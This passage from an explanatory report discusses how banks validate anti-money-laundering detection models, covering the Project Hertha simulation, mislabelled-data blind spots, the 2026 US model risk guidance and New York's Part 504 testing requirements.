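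A payment system's model could help expose a blind spot at one bank because it uses different data. The BIS Innovation Hub found that banks did best when their own models learned when to rely on the payment system's scores. But the payment system would also need the banks to report what their investigations found, so the banks' wrong labels could end up in both models. A mistake by one of eight banks would probably have less influence on the payment system's model than on that bank's own model.

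The simulation is realistic in some respects. The team checked its legitimate payments against UK statistics and made criminal accounts rare. But the simulation had no business accounts, so it can't be used to test detection of laundering through companies. Experts invented the criminal networks, and real launderers may behave differently. Every account also had a correct label, unlike in a real bank.

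Those correct labels would make the data useful for studying poisoning. Researchers could mislabel a few cases of one pattern, train a model on the data, and see whether seeded tests or comparisons between models found the resulting blind spot, though Project Hertha did not try this. The researchers would know exactly what each method had missed, which a bank can never know about its own customers.

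### What the rules require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced the US guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

The new guidance describes three parts of validation. Reviewers assess whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They compare its outputs with what happened. Once the model is in use, they monitor whether it still works as customers and products change. The guidance suggests comparing a model with others as one way to assess its design. It also says that banks should validate suppliers' models, even when the supplier keeps the code or data secret, and that experts who challenge a model should be independent.

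Seeded tests and reviews of unflagged transactions can supply some of the data on laundering outcomes that banks lack, and they would fit the guidance well. But the guidance isn't prescriptive, so it doesn't require a bank to use them or to report recall for each pattern. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

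Its scope is also limited. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that screens customers. It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules, which may include some systems that match names against sanctions lists. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control the excluded tools.

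New York's Part 504, a state regulation in force since 2017, requires the banks and money transmitters it covers to test the systems they use for money laundering monitoring and sanctions filtering. Firms must test these systems from end to end, before and after they go into use. Where relevant, the tests must cover how data moves between systems, how the software codes transactions, the detection logic, model validation, and the final output. Each year, the board or a senior officer must confirm that the firm complies.

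A test of this kind should catch an error like NatWest's but might miss a poisoned blind spot, because Part 504 does not specify which criminal patterns a firm must test, how many cases it must use, or what share of them the system must flag.
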